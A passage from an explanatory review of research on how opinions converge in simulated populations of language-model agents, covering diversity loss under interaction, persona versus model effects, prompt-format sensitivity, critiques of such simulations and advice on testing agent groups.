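independent agents, which is about seven when ρ is 0.1 and about two when it is 0.5. Fadel and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models that gave the same wrong answers far more often than chance would predict. The more accurate models did so most.

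Their own experiment tested how much diversity interaction removes on top of this. Each group had 25 agents with roles such as nurse or factory worker, all running the same small model. The researchers gave the agents balanced starting positions on abortion, climate policy, immigration or the political direction of a country. The agents then wrote short statements for ten rounds. In a parallel run, the same agents saw only their own earlier statements. The researchers used the variance of opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, as their measure of diversity:

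| Condition | Variance after round 1 | Variance after round 10 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% |
| Ring with a few shortcuts, about 6 neighbours | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two loosely linked blocks, 6 to 7 neighbours | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% |

In 98 of 108 comparisons, opinions in the group ended with less variance than those of the same agents in isolation. In 53 of these balanced groups, every agent that still took a side took the same one, whereas averaging would have brought the groups close to neutral. Groups became more extreme on average, while isolated agents became more moderate.

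Variance is an imperfect measure of independence, because independent agents may agree when the evidence is clear. The researchers also created the starting spread by assigning positions. Their first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned position, but later prompts did not, which may explain some of the variance lost among isolated agents. The comparison between groups and isolated agents is more reliable because both started from identical first statements.

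Fadel and colleagues tried three ways to slow the loss. The first had agents write a private reply before a public one and rely on their own view. The second had them reason from the concerns of their role. The third changed how they saw opposing arguments. The software removed names and near-duplicates, grouped arguments by side, and let an agent change its position only if it moved the same way whichever side's arguments came first. A devil's advocate also challenged agents whose positions had stopped changing.

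Without these measures, variance halved after 2.8 rounds on average, and each measure delayed this by about one round. Reordering the arguments worked best. It left twice as much variance at the end and no unanimous groups, compared with 21 without it, but variance still halved in 91 of 108 groups. The language model that scored opinions also helped run this method, so the real benefit may be smaller than measured.

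### Lasting differences between individuals

In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, people stay different because each remains attached to a starting opinion. Personas are meant to do something similar for agents, but they compete with the habits of the underlying model. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, compared the two in October 2026. They simulated 214 small social networks with 20 to 40 agents, personas from real Moltbook accounts, and two to four different models per network. By giving the same persona to different models in turn, they could estimate how much of the variation in comments per post came from each:

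| Models in the network | Explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

In 94 percent of the two- and three-model networks that included gpt-oss-20b, its posts attracted the most comments per agent. A simple classifier identified the model behind a text 92 percent of the time and the persona 33 percent of the time. The comparison understates the influence of personas, because the classifier chose among five models but 43 personas. Personas clearly affected the text, since guessing would identify them only about 2 percent of the time.

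The apparent growth with the number of models could also be due largely to which models were included. Every four-model network contained both gpt-oss-20b and Magistral Small, which attracted the fewest comments of any model, but only one of the ten possible pairs of models contains both.

Comments also measure attention rather than agreement. But the simulated feed promoted posts with many comments, so a model whose posts attract many comments could spread its leaning further than its share of agents would suggest. The researchers did not test this.

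In one of Yang's tests, two communities with opposed starting positions closed about half of the gap between them, but the whole gap remained when the prompt gave agents a confirmation bias. None of the five models moved away from a hostile neighbour without being prompted to. So the assumption that individual differences last holds only partly, and a persona stabilises an agent's opinions much less than a person's history stabilises theirs.

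### A response unaffected by wording

In the classical models, agents respond to what others think, regardless of how a question presents those opinions. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of presentation in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, and described the same strategic persona in either a paragraph or a bulleted list. Cooperation rates differed between the two versions by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, about 77 with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and one with DeepSeek V3.2.

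Other changes mattered much less. Presenting the history of the game differently had only small effects, and rewording the prompt did not change the responses Yang measured. The assumption therefore fails badly for some models and some changes, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

### One update, every agent

People are sensitive to wording too, but nobody can change how a whole human population responds overnight, as a developer can with every agent that runs a model. Suppose a large group has no built-in leaning, the majority force is 2, and 98 percent of agents hold one option. If an update lowers the force to 0.9 and all agents answer again, 85 percent choose that option. After another round, 78 percent do, and the majority continues to shrink toward half.

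If an operator quickly restored the old version, the majority would grow back. But once the group is almost evenly split, chance decides which option wins. Using models from several developers limits how many agents one update affects, although it doesn't help if the developers make similar changes.

### Objections to simulated populations

Critics argue that many results of language-model simulations come from the design of the experiment. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed the field and found that researchers had not done enough to validate their simulations. They warn that language models may make this old problem worse, because the models are hard to interpret and their results are hard to replicate.

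The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) assesses 576 simulations in more detail against six requirements, including varied agents, genuine interaction and prompts that do not dictate the result. It found that 91.1 percent violated at least one. When its authors removed an instruction to show confirmation bias from one experiment, the share of agents that believed a false news story fell from 56 to 33 percent. But a result about how networks of friends grow held after the experiment was redesigned, so not every finding was an artefact.

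Models may also recognise a classic experiment. Six recent models identified the purpose of the 576 simulations in 65.2 percent of cases. Recognition alone doesn't show that a model changes its behaviour, but in one reproduction the pattern predicted by the theory fell by 26 percentage points when the purpose was hidden. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a familiar game with unusual symbols would help, and suggest inventing a new game instead. They add that people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook solution in coordination games.

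One reply is that researchers can study the agents themselves, not as stand-ins for people. Ferrarotti and colleagues call for a "sociology of machines" on these grounds, and *The PIMMUR Principles* limits its criticism to claims about human society. This answers the complaint that agents are unlike people, but the objection about prompts remains, because a result that depends on one researcher's prompt template may not occur among agents with other instructions.

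Many of the models are also old or small. Those in Fadel and colleagues' experiment had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. Yang's results show that newer models still influence one another, but also that they differ greatly. In most of the experiments, a bad answer had no real consequences. Much the same may be true for an agent that comments on a forum, but one that has to complete a task could have good reason to resist a mistaken majority.

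### Testing and designing groups

Ye and colleagues respond to such criticism by asking researchers to test more thoroughly when they make stronger claims. An exploratory result needs testing on a few variations of the prompt and model, while policy advice needs testing on many more. This also answers the objection that thorough testing costs too much, since a small laboratory can make a narrower claim that needs fewer tests.

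Tests for a planned deployment would need to use the agents' real memory and feed. They would also need to include the comparisons already described, which involve isolated agents, different starting majorities and different group sizes. Testers would also add committed agents and then remove them to see whether the group recovers. They would have to repeat the tests after every model update. Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that software can replay an interaction with one element changed, so testers could alter a single message and trace its effects.

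A handful of runs is too few to find rare outcomes. If a harmful shift occurs in 5 percent of groups, ten runs have only a 40 percent chance of including one. It takes 59 runs to raise that chance to 95 percent.

Evidence is mixed on whether using varied models guards against these shifts. Savcisens and colleagues' specialist models still moved closer together after seeing one another's answers, and the errors and leanings that models share limit how much a mixture can help. Testers would need to check that the chosen models make different mistakes and that no single model receives most of the attention.

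Limiting what agents see of one another's choices may help more. In one reproduction in *The PIMMUR Principles*, agents followed the group less when they had to infer its opinion from a discussion than when the prompt listed how many others had chosen each answer. Restricting the number of neighbours is less dependable. Fadel and colleagues' ring network kept more variance than the fully connected one, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they used the agents' self-declared positions. In some naming-game populations, having fewer neighbours even made it easier for a committed minority to overturn the group.

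Collecting every agent's answer privately before any agent reads another's has the clearest rationale. In the groups Fadel and colleagues studied, 62 to 69 percent of the total loss of variance had occurred by the second round, so they recommend this measure, though they did not test it separately. Private replies that agents wrote after reading the others lost half their variance as quickly as statements in ordinary groups did, so privacy seems to help only beforehand. Collecting answers first would not stop the later discussion from converging, but operators would still have the original answers to count.
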